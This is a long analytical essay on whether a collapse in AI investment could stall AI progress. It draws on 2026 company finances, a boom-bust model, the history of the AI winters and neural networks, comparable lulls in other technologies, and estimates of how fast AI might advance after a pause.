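The Wall Street Journal's report of 3 December, which the Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), was worse news because it described a real halt in growth. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said in a November interview that annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The Journal reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The Journal's unnamed sources largely blamed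 the cool reception of GPT-6.2.

OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized revenue. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it was not about to run out of money, but it had to shrink its latest funding round and accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it wanted.

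Some of the growth OpenAI lost probably went to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 launched in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The shift is bad for anyone who lent against OpenAI's contracts, but the money is still being spent on AI.

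Anthropic made the largest public offering ever on 19 November, even though it listed during the Nasdaq's worst week in six years. The Wall Street Journal and 虎嗅网 put the proceeds at about $81 billion, which is better supported than the $91 billion that an AFP report in The Standard (2026) gave without explanation. Banks that run a share offering often have an option to sell up to 15% more shares, which could explain the gap. The shares fell below their $83 offer price within days, then rose to 45% above it by 3 December.

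### Whether anyone has cut spending

At the end of October, the hyperscalers still planned to spend more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up their plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The total is as much as $828 billion. In mid-November, fund managers still saw a cut in this spending as something that might happen in the next six months.

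Nvidia has come closest to retreating. It had invested in some of its own customers and backed their data centre loans, but now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so. This could hurt the neoclouds badly, since they have few other ways to borrow cheaply.

| Step towards slower AI development | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dearer borrowing | Severe for neoclouds, and noticeable even for the strongest hyperscalers |
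| Postponed data centres | No large company appeared to have cut its plans |
| Fewer chip orders | Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year |
| Smaller training budgets | Developers had paused training for safety reasons, but not to save money |
| Departures of staff | Many researchers had changed employers, mostly within AI |

The later steps would take time to show up. Nvidia's latest revenue came from orders that customers placed before the worst of the sell-off, and a data centre that a company postpones today would not have trained a model until about 2028.

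Customers' plans are also unclear. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their company's AI budget. *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?* (Pueyo, 2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that 60% of enterprises are cutting their AI spending. Both could be true if companies are looking for cheaper ways to run each task while their total bill keeps growing. PYMNTS also ran its survey between May and July, when AI shares were still popular.

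### Where the chain can break

The hyperscalers could keep building without borrowing. In their latest quarter, cash from operations covered 86% of spending at the five companies that PYMNTS examined. Cutting spending by 14% would have brought them into balance as a group, and spending would still have been 88% higher than a year before. Their finances differ widely, since Microsoft has cash to spare while Oracle depends heavily on borrowing. The companies also need cash for other things, such as dividends. Still, a credit crisis would probably put some neoclouds out of business long before it stopped the hyperscalers from building.

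Revenue from customers could also keep development going, as Anthropic's successful listing suggests. But if an AI bubble burst and caused a wider recession, customers would have less to spend on AI just when its developers most needed the money. The economist Paul Krugman argued in November that such a burst would almost surely cause a recession, and that recovery would be painfully slow.

Governments could replace some private money. 虎嗅网 reports that China's share of world private investment in AI fell from 17.8% in 2021 to 3.6% in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which mostly counts commercial venture investment. But it also reports that a Chinese database recorded 307.7 billion yuan of AI funding in the first half of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. Much of the difference between these trends is money from state and local government funds, which the Index mostly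 leaves out. These funds may invest for reasons other than a quick profit, so they could keep investing through a crash. But governments can lose interest too, and cuts in public research money contributed to the AI winter of the late 1980s.

A crash would also leave behind data centres that somebody else could use. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and many went bankrupt. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up and the networks came into use. If a bankrupt firm's $10 billion data centre sells for $3 billion, the new owner can charge much lower rents and still make money. Researchers at universities and small companies could then run experiments they can't afford today.

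Surplus capacity would only help for a while, because AI chips lose value much faster than optical fibre. A five-year-old chip may cost more to run than a new one that does the same work. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but someone would have to buy new chips for them. Surplus capacity could therefore support AI research through a slump of a few years, but not through a stall of ten or twenty.

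### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, built a mathematical model to find out whether overinvestment alone can cause a crash. It follows four quantities for each technology: the supply x, the unmet demand y, the investment z and the market capacity u, which is the ceiling on demand. A prime marks how fast each one changes:

x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

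z′ = αxy − cz

u′ = σ × max(0, S)

Investment creates supply at a rate b, and supply wears out at a rate d. Unmet demand grows at a rate r until it nears the ceiling u, and falls when supply meets it. Sales, αxy, attract more investment, which otherwise fades at a rate c. In the last equation, S measures how far demand for related technologies exceeds demand for this one, so progress in chips, for example, can enlarge the market for AI. The constant σ sets the strength of this effect.

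A boom starts when there is a lot of unmet demand. Sales attract investment, but the investment takes time to turn into supply. Once the supply arrives, it uses up demand faster than demand can recover. Sales then fall, investment dries up, and supply shrinks until demand recovers.

Whether the market settles down depends mainly on α, the rate at which sales attract investment. For a single technology with the paper's standard values, investment dies out if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market reaches a steady state. Above that, it goes through booms and busts forever, even without an outside shock.

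Linking several technologies makes a bust more likely. Roman and Bertolotti simulated ten technologies, each connected to five others on average. With α and σ both at 0.001, the market settled down. When they raised σ to 0.005, it went through irregular booms and busts, with each boom generally larger than the last, until demand collapsed to zero. The market became unstable sooner when a few technologies had most of the connections. This may be a concern for AI, because many companies depend on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's contracts.

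The model can't predict when a crash will come. Roman and Bertolotti chose its values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to the AI industry, so a unit of time in the model does not correspond to any number of months or years. No one knows the true value of α or σ for AI either. Even good estimates might not help much, because the linked market is chaotic. Two simulations whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon produced very different results. Roman and Bertolotti compare their simulated busts with sales records for NFTs, a type of digital collectible, but the two match only in general shape.

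The final collapse may also be partly a product of the equations. Demand in the model grows in proportion to itself, so it can never recover from zero, although real customers can come back. The model has no variable for debt or for what AI systems can do, and each technology has its own investment, so money never moves from one to another. The model supports the claim that enthusiasm can cause a bust without a plateau, but it can't show whether investors would leave AI for something else.

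### Where money went after earlier disappointments

A study in 虎嗅网 covers 1,742 funding rounds and valuations from 914 AI companies, grouped by field and adjusted for inflation. A field's funding fell by more than half from the previous year in 14 of the 84 cases where the two years could be compared. Enterprise AI and office automation, for example, raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Funding for medical AI fell 75% after its peak in 2021.

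Meanwhile, other AI fields grew. Companies building the most advanced models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022, $18 billion in 2023, $93.1 billion in 2025 and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

Investors have sometimes returned to a field that had disappointed them. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Investors were choosier the second time. Waymo received 68% of the money from 2024 to 2026, whereas Cruise, the best-funded company in the first wave, had received 23% of that wave's money.

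For AI as a whole, the study uses AI Index figures for private investment, which it gives as $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. Investment fell 28% in the first two years, then rose to 2.4 times its 2021 peak. According to the study, the worst single year since 2013 was 2022, when private investment fell 22%. Grunewald found a larger fall of 49% in 2015, but he measured corporate investment, which also includes acquisitions, so one very large takeover can raise the total one year and cause a drop the next. The AI Index figures therefore support the study's main claim for venture funding, though less clearly for all the money in AI.

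This result has three limitations. The sample includes only companies that had been important in their fields, so it leaves out many small failures. The study adds up funding by field and does not follow individual investors, so it can't show that the people who gave up on computer vision later funded language models. The database contains only AI companies, so the study couldn't detect money moving into biotechnology or fusion.

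Developers of advanced models also received far more money: $294.2 billion in 2026, more than 26 times what self-driving companies raised in 2021. When computer vision disappointed investors, other AI fields could easily absorb the money, but no other AI field is nearly large enough to absorb this much. The study's result also doesn't cover the hyperscalers' even larger spending on data centres. The study is therefore weak evidence about what investors would do if language models disappointed them.

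### What a rival technology would need

Investors could leave AI without a rival technology to move into. The fund managers in Bank of America's survey were moving towards bonds, and 36% expected shares outside the United States to do best in 2027, while 17% expected gold to. Hyperscalers that stopped building data centres could return the cash to their shareholders.

To replace AI as the main destination for investment, a technology would need to have uses for hundreds of billions of dollars a year and offer a believable prospect of profit. It would also need to stay attractive to investors after an AI crash, which would be difficult for any field that depends on AI or sells to AI developers.

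None of the usual candidates is close to the necessary size. AI companies received 82.7% of American venture capital in 2026, according to 虎嗅网, which leaves about 17% for quantum computing, most of biotechnology, fusion and everything else. AI ventures worldwide raised $482 billion in the first three quarters. If the United States received 83% of that, as it did of private AI investment in 2025, all other American ventures raised about $84 billion. This estimate is rough because the figures may not count exactly the same deals, and it leaves out government money and the research budgets of large drug companies. Still, $84 billion is far less than the $230 billion that five technology companies spent on property and equipment in a single quarter.

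However, investors have changed their minds quickly before. In 2021, when financial technology, cryptocurrency and business software were also popular, AI received 35.3% of American venture capital. Its share more than doubled in five years, so it could presumably fall just as fast.

Robotics, which looks like a natural place for AI money and engineers to go, has been declining along with AI. About 30 Chinese robotics firms closed in 2026, according to 72news.ru's *В Китае с начала года закрылись около 30 робототехнических компаний* (2026). One of them, Infore Robotics, was valued at $500 million within ten months of its founding, but its products never sold in large numbers. Shares in Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, halved between August and late October, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Hong Kong site etnet. Most of the excitement about robots comes from the hope that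 AI will let them handle unfamiliar tasks, so a plateau in AI would remove much of the reason to invest in them.

Biotechnology is less dependent on AI, since drug companies raised money long before language models existed. But its fashionable part, companies that use AI to discover drugs, does depend on it. Their funding rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. They might survive a plateau in language models, because they often use more specialised systems, but investors who had just lost money on AI might not make the distinction.

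Fusion and quantum computing rely less on AI as a tool, though fusion would lose some of its appeal if data centres stopped needing so much new electricity. Their main difficulty is that both are still far from large sales. Either could become a serious rival to AI after a breakthrough, such as a fusion plant that reliably sold cheap power or a quantum computer that did something valuable for ordinary businesses.

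Researchers are harder to move than money because their skills have to be useful in the new field. In 虎嗅网's data, 29% of the founders of Chinese companies that make AI-driven robots came from the previous wave of AI companies, with self-driving engineers the main source. At the leading American model developers, 38% of founders came from other leading developers and 27% from large technology companies. When AI companies fail, others usually absorb them, as happened to 70% of the companies in the database that closed or sold themselves since 2023. Sometimes a large company hires the people without buying the company. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.ai's technology and hire back its founders. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy two years later, but the founders' expertise had stayed in AI.

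These figures cover only moves into AI companies, so they can't show how many people left the field. Still, most people in AI would have good reason to stay while any AI employer was hiring. A programmer who trains language models could move to robotics or drug discovery fairly easily, but would need years of study to design a fusion reactor. Finance and ordinary software companies may be more likely destinations, since they already pay well for people who can program and analyse data.

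Losing researchers would contribute more to a decades-long AI stall than losing investors. A fund manager who sells AI shares can buy them back within hours, but a researcher who spends ten years in another industry will have forgotten a good deal and trained no students during that time.

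## What past lulls show about how long a stall lasts

AI's two funding slumps each lasted about six years. But neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, were out of fashion for most of the period from 1969 to 2012. Electric cars, American nuclear construction and crewed flights to the Moon also stalled for decades, for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

### The first winter, 1974–1980

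Early AI researchers promised a lot. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Programs at the time could prove theorems in logic or reason about coloured blocks on a table, but only when the problems were small and well defined.

Researchers assumed that faster computers with more memory would let the same programs handle bigger problems, according to *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022). In many problems, though, the number of possible plans grows too quickly for that to work. If a program must choose among ten options at each step, a five-step task has 100,000 possible plans and a twenty-step task has 10²⁰. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

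Governments paid for most of this work, and they lost patience. In 1966 the American ALPAC report judged machine translation a failure. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the "major impact" its researchers had promised. His report convinced the government to end support for AI at nearly all British universities, according to *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003). DARPA, the US military research agency, began to demand timelines and concrete results. It cut its funding for academic AI in 1973–74, according to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article.

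Lighthill's standard was harsh. In a debate with him, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy recalled, in a passage that Menzies reprinted, that Lighthill's colleagues carried on and made considerable advances.

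### Expert systems and the second winter, 1987–1993

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one, R1, to work out which parts belonged in each customer's order. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in such systems, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator 2026), which compares that boom with the present one. Japan's government also began a ten-year programme worth more than $1.3 billion.

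The main difficulty with expert systems was getting the knowledge into the computer. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, needed about 600 rules, and its developers got them by interviewing doctors at length. A system for another branch of medicine would need new interviews. Expert systems couldn't learn, so someone had to revise the rules whenever the facts changed, and they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Even good ones often saved little work, since, as Senator points out, diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job.

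The hardware business failed for a different reason. Companies such as Symbolics sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and the specialised machines couldn't compete. The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. A year later the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI.

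By 1994, the term "artificial intelligence" put buyers off. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Dr. Dobb's Journal, recalled that the phrase had once "worked magic with venture capitalists" but had since become such a liability that companies using AI found it wise to hide it.

### How far the field fell

The best records come from AAAI, the society that runs the main American AI conference. Researchers submitted 817 papers to its 1986 meeting, about twice as many as in 1984. In 1988, a year after the AI winter is usually said to have begun, AAAI still counted 5,588 paying attendees and 96 vendors. Attendance later fell, and Menzies found that it was stable from 1995 at a level far below its mid-1980s peak.

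In March 1993, AAAI (1993) recorded that income from exhibitors "has plummeted as a result of the industry redirection to other areas". The table compares AAAI's 1992 income with its published figures for 1989.

| AAAI income from | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference exhibits | $515,600 | $273,000 | −47% |
| Conference tutorials | $671,549 | $245,746 | −63% |
| Its magazine | $187,729 | $73,415 | −61% |
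| Membership | $470,651 | $446,031 | −5% |

The conference figures are not quite comparable, because AAAI held the 1989 event jointly with the field's international conference. But the magazine's income fell just as steeply, while income from members barely changed. Companies selling AI products and people who wanted a quick introduction to the subject apparently left much faster than researchers. AAAI itself was never in danger. According to its former treasurer in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan 2005), the boom had brought it substantial income, some of which it invested. Its reserves grew from $6.0 million to $7.0 million between the two sets of accounts.

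Figures like these probably exaggerate the decline in AI work, because some researchers carried on under names such as "data mining" and went to other conferences. The slump was also uneven around the world. In *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems*, Liebowitz (1997) described South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore as rapidly growing centres of expert-system development.

AI systems also kept improving in some areas. DARPA claimed that AI planning software had saved more money during the 1991 Gulf War than the agency had ever invested in AI research. DARPA had an interest in saying so, but other results were public. In 1995 a computer vision system steered a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. Two years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

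### Hendler's three conditions

James Hendler, an AI researcher who lived through the second AI winter, explained it in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008). *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises his account as three conditions that came together: governments had cut funding, researchers stopped taking credit for AI's successes, and the hardware for running AI became much cheaper.

Hendler argued that the funding cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect, because projects with approved money continued until they finished. But on that timing, cuts made in 1973–74 would have had their full effect between 1978 and 1984, and AI was booming by the end of that period. The cancelled military spending of 1988 looks like a more direct cause of the lull that followed. Today most of the money comes from companies, which can change their plans within months, although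 data centres they had already ordered would keep opening for a year or two after a cut.

The credit problem concerned expert systems, which were successful in industry. In Hendler's view, AI researchers "disowned" them and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Funders then compared AI's promises with its least finished work. Something similar could happen if researchers decided that language models were a dead end and said so loudly, as LeCun already does. But a company that pays for a coding model can judge for itself whether the model is useful, so researchers' opinions have less influence than they did when government officials were the main customers.

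Cheap hardware is the hardest of the three conditions to apply to the present. It ruined the companies that sold Lisp machines and undermined the standing of the laboratories that owned them. An equivalent today would be cheap chips and free models taking business from OpenAI and Anthropic, and price competition has already hurt Chinese developers. But cheap hardware also lets more people do research, and neural networks later depended on it, so it threatens particular companies more than the technology. Wilson considers all three conditions too subjective to say firmly whether they hold now.

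### Senator's comparison with the present boom

Several of the similarities Senator describes are real. Researchers have again concentrated on one approach. The number of AAAI papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. Language models also share some of expert systems' weaknesses: they still don't learn continually on the job, and they often help with only part of what a professional does. Senator also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But that figure dates from 2025, and a pilot may fail because the project was badly chosen. Expert-system projects also failed for ordinary business reasons.

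The hardware comparison is weaker. Small firms made few Lisp machines, mainly for research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and work alongside the rest of a customer's computers. A cheaper general-purpose machine is unlikely to overtake them the way Sun's workstations overtook Symbolics.

The biggest technical difference is how the systems get their knowledge. Expert systems stopped improving largely because people had to write the rules. Language models learn from text automatically, so moving into a new subject doesn't require years of interviewing experts. They could still run short of text or of ways to check their answers, but these limits have not stopped them from improving so far.

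The present boom is also far bigger. Senator cites figures showing that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. After inflation, that is more than 80 times the 1985 figure. AI also has far more paying customers now, and 78% of organisations were using it for at least one purpose. The boom could still end in a crash, and because of its size, more people would lose money.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and loses its funding, as happened to expert systems. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks realism is the most likely, and hopes for it, but gives no probabilities.

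If the AI boom deflated slowly, investors would be comfortable, but AI progress could still stall. Rule-based processing remained in use after the 1980s as a feature of Oracle's databases, where it was useful to businesses but didn't lead to more capable AI. Language models could similarly be built into every office program and hardly improve.

### The long neglect of neural networks

The two funding winters add up to about twelve years. Neural networks were out of favour for far longer, including during the expert-systems boom.

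A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable weight. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early version called the perceptron, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right in 50 attempts. A single perceptron unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, multiplies each by a weight and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t:

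w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of such machines. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. For the unit to get all four cases right, its weights must satisfy four conditions:

- When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
- When only x₁ is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ is more than t.
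- When only x₂ is 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ is more than t.
- When both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

These contradict one another. If both weights are more than t, their sum is more than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The sum therefore can't be t or less, so no amount of training can find weights that meet all the conditions.

Adding a second layer of units solves the problem, but in 1969 no way to train such a network was widely known. Many people took the result as evidence against neural networks in general, and funding shrank. Competition within AI made things worse. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, Mackworth (2005) admits that the field's early researchers established their own approach partly by "vigorously attacking and excluding" alternatives, including neural networks and probability theory.

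A few people kept working on neural networks. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima proposed the neocognitron in 1980, a layered network for recognising images and an ancestor of modern vision systems. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which solved the problem of training networks with many layers. The method starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to it. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers still train language models this way.

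Backpropagation made neural networks popular again for some years. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's group used it to read handwritten digits, and banks later used the technology to process cheques. But the networks were slow to train, and by the late 1990s many researchers preferred other methods that worked as well on small datasets and were easier to analyse. From 2004, CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, supported a small group around Hinton that kept working on neural networks.

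The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Its five guesses per photograph left out the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training it took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The field then grew quickly, and attendance at the large AI conferences rose 3.76-fold between 2011 and 2019, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*.

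By 2012, AlexNet's training method had been famous for 26 years. The changes since 1986 had mostly come from outside AI. Video-game players had paid for the development of fast graphics chips, and the internet had supplied the 1.2 million labelled photographs used in training. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012.

This history helps explain why people date the second winter so differently. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, says the winter lasted until the early 2010s, about twenty years past the usual end date. That is too long for AI as a whole, because Google and Amazon were already using search and recommendation methods successfully in the 2000s. It fits neural networks better, though even they did well for a time after 1986.

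If language models plateaued, AI funding might recover within a few years and go to another kind of AI. The approach that eventually worked could still spend decades in a few small laboratories, perhaps because it needed better hardware. Researchers in 1990 could not reliably tell that neural networks were the approach to back.

### Three long lulls outside AI

The long lulls in electric cars, nuclear power and Moon flights help explain how such lulls work, but they can't show how common they are. These lulls are well known because they lasted so long, and many other technologies recovered after a few bad years.

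**Electric cars.** American manufacturers built 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars in 1900. Petrol cars soon outsold electric ones because they could go further and refuel quickly, and mass production made them much cheaper. From 1912, electric starters began to replace the hand crank, which had been one of the best reasons to avoid petrol cars. Electric cars had almost vanished by the mid-1930s. Car makers and their engineers moved to petrol, and battery companies sold starter batteries for petrol cars. Electric motors survived in vehicles that didn't need to go far, such as forklifts and British milk floats.

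California tried to bring electric cars back in 1990 by requiring car makers to sell some. General Motors leased about 1,100 EV1s, then took them back and crushed most of them after the state weakened the rule. The lasting revival depended on lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold in 1991 for camcorders. Laptops and phones created a huge market for these batteries, and the first Tesla, in 2008, ran on thousands of laptop-style cells. Subsidies and emissions rules then helped sales grow. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids.

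American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the early 1970s because they expected electricity use to keep growing by about 7% a year. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew much more slowly, and high interest rates added to the cost of projects that were already slow and expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, some of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to stricter rules and further delays.

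Money that might have gone into nuclear power went into coal plants and later gas. Many nuclear engineers stayed in the industry, running existing reactors or building smaller ones for the navy, but the companies that had built large power stations lost their experience. France and South Korea kept building, and China later did too. Climate policy and federal loan guarantees helped restart construction in the US. When Georgia's Vogtle plant added two reactors in 2023 and 2024, they were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Westinghouse, which designed them, went bankrupt during construction. Interest in nuclear power has since grown because data centres need electricity, so an AI stall could set the industry back again.

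**Flights beyond low Earth orbit.** The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and had little reason to continue once it had won. NASA received over 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s and only about 1% a decade later. The last crew to visit the Moon returned in December 1972. NASA put its remaining money for human spaceflight mainly into the Space Shuttle, which couldn't leave low Earth orbit. Many of the several hundred thousand people who had worked on Apollo found other jobs.

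In 1989 and 2004, US presidents announced plans to return to the Moon, and both failed for lack of money or political support. The current programme, Artemis, began in 2017, and NASA scheduled its first crewed flight around the Moon for 2026. China's plan to land astronauts by 2030 has helped keep American politicians interested.

### What keeps a lull going

Progress on electric cars and neural networks stalled for decades because both needed things that their own developers couldn't make. Electric cars needed a light, cheap battery, and neural networks needed fast chips and a lot of data. More effort within either field would probably have shortened the delay only slightly. In both cases, people buying consumer electronics unintentionally paid for most of the missing technology.

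Chip progress could help AI less in a future stall than it did in the second winter. Chips kept improving then because people wanted personal computers and video games. Today AI companies are among the chip industry's biggest customers, so a collapse in AI spending would remove much of the money that pays for better chips. Phones and ordinary computers would still support some progress. If ending the stall instead required a new idea, such as a way for models to learn continually, cheaper chips would help researchers test more candidates, but they might still not find one that works.

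Losing to a better rival looks like a smaller danger. Petrol cars held electric cars back for so long because they did the same job better and took their customers. Fusion or biotechnology could draw investors away from AI, but neither can replace a language model for a company that uses one to write software. The rival most likely to take language models' customers is another kind of AI, and that would keep AI advancing.

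The internet is the closest precedent for a technology that draws money and researchers away from AI without doing what AI does. AAAI's income from exhibits had already fallen by almost half by 1992, when few people had heard of the web, so the internet doesn't explain the start of the second AI winter. It probably prolonged the winter by offering programmers exciting work elsewhere. But internet companies then hired AI researchers to improve search and advertising, and later paid for much of the deep learning boom. A new technology that drew people away from AI could also end up needing their skills.

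Lost skills made a return to nuclear construction and Moon flights more expensive. Around 2013, NASA engineers had to take apart an old Saturn V rocket engine to understand it fully, because its builders had made many small adjustments by hand that weren't in the drawings. AI is better protected, since anyone can keep copies of its code, papers and freely available models. But companies keep many of their training methods secret, and some of what their staff know about running tens of thousands of chips together is probably not written down. Neural networks survived with few researchers because one person could do useful experiments on an ordinary computer, but a small group couldn't keep practising today's largest training runs.

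Dependence on a single funder ended Apollo and badly damaged British AI in the 1970s. AI now has several competing developers, and its money comes from investors, governments and paying customers. This diversity is the best reason to expect a funding slump to be short, although the industry still relies heavily on a few large cloud companies.

But revenue doesn't guarantee progress. American reactors supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity through most of the construction lull, and their owners became much better at running them. If language models plateaued, their developers might similarly find it profitable to make existing models cheaper and cut back on research into new ones. AI could then have hundreds of millions of users throughout a stall.

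State competition can help to end a lull, as the renewed race to the Moon suggests, but the evidence from AI is less clear. The governments of Japan, the United States and Britain all put new money into AI in the 1980s, as Toosi and colleagues describe, but they may have been responding to the success of expert systems more than to one another. Rivalry between the United States and China would probably keep some money in AI through a slump today. But governments compete only while they expect to gain from it. If both came to believe that language models had reached their limit, neither would need to outspend the other on bigger ones.

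The last possible cause of a stall is regulation. Senator worries that companies racing one another could cause a disaster, which would almost certainly bring heavy-handed rules and dry up funding. The nuclear case suggests that rules do the most damage to an industry already in financial trouble. Nuclear rules also stopped very little outside the United States. AI developers could move abroad more easily than a power company, since they can serve customers over the internet from almost anywhere. For regulation alone to hold AI back worldwide for decades, the major powers would have to agree on it and enforce it, which would be a deliberate pause rather than a stall.

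## How fast AI could advance when work resumes

If AI stalled for twenty years and somebody then found a better method, they would have much cheaper computers than today's developers, so AI might improve faster after the lull than it did before. That depends mainly on how much chips improve without AI investment, how much investors will spend on the new method, and how much computing the method needs.

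### Resources that build up during a lull

Leicht argues that progress right after a plateau could be explosive. Many industries need computing power, energy and skilled people, so the supply of all three may keep growing while AI research is stuck. He calls the unused resources an overhang, which developers can use all at once when a new method arrives or investors return.

As an example, he imagines a world in which developers invented language models when computing was 100 times cheaper. In reality, OpenAI needed four years for the 10,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the imagined world, it could have trained a model with 100 times GPT-2's compute, halfway to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, for what it spent on GPT-2. Governments would have had much less time to respond.

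Plentiful hardware also lets people run more copies of a system. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. As soon as one such system existed, there would probably be many.

Leicht also describes an adoption overhang, which has little to do with chips. Hardly anyone depended on language models when ChatGPT came out, so a wrong answer or an outage did little harm, and users had given it little data worth leaking. After a long plateau, hospitals, banks and government offices might have used language models for decades. A supplier could then switch their existing software to a much stronger model, and thousands of institutions might rely on it within weeks, before anyone had found its faults.

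This could happen even if chips had hardly improved. It would require people to keep using AI through the lull, which they might well do. The adoption overhang would be smaller if the new system worked too differently from a language model to fit into the old software, or if regulators had to approve it separately, as they might in medicine.

### A worked example over 20 years

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every d years, the same budget buys 2^(T/d) times as much after T years. With a doubling every 2.5 years, the same budget would buy 256 times as much after a 20-year lull. If the loss of AI customers slowed chip progress to a doubling every five years, it would buy only 16 times as much.

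A training run that cost $1.6 billion before the lull would then cost about $6 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. Many small companies could raise $6 million, which would let far more groups try a new method than can train a leading model today.

These gains are less dramatic when compared with the recent growth in training compute, which has been four- to fivefold a year, largely because developers kept spending more. At fourfold a year, a 256-fold gain takes four years and a 16-fold gain takes two. So twenty years of cheaper chips would give developers only as much extra compute as they have recently added every four years. AI would still be far behind where uninterrupted growth would have put it, assuming such growth was possible, but developers could add those four years' worth of compute all at once.

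To do that, they would need the old budget. The table shows how much compute the first large training run after the lull could use, as a multiple of the largest run before it.

| Budget compared with before the lull | Chips double every 2.5 years | Chips double every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 256x | 16x |
| One tenth | 26x | 1.6x |
| One hundredth | 2.6x | 0.16x |

Investors who had lost money on AI would probably start with a small budget, near the bottom of the table. Suppose they began with a hundredth of the old budget and tripled it every year, roughly the rate at which the cost of the largest runs grew before 2026. The budget would then take more than four years to return to its old level. With chips also improving by about 1.3x a year, compute would grow about fourfold a year, no faster than before the lull.

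### How far chip progress depends on AI

AI chips are improving faster than in either of these cases. Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Twenty years at that rate would multiply it by about 2,900, though three years of data are too few for such a long projection. Epoch's 90% range for yearly growth is 36% to 66%, which over 20 years would multiply performance per dollar by between about 470 and 25,000.

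An older study by Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. If chip progress continues as before during a lull in AI, a doubling every 2.5 years is therefore a slightly cautious guess.

Figures like these also leave out some costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers only the purchase price of the chips, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. If chips became cheaper much faster than they became more energy-efficient, electricity would make up most of the cost of a training run, and that cost would fall more slowly than chip prices.

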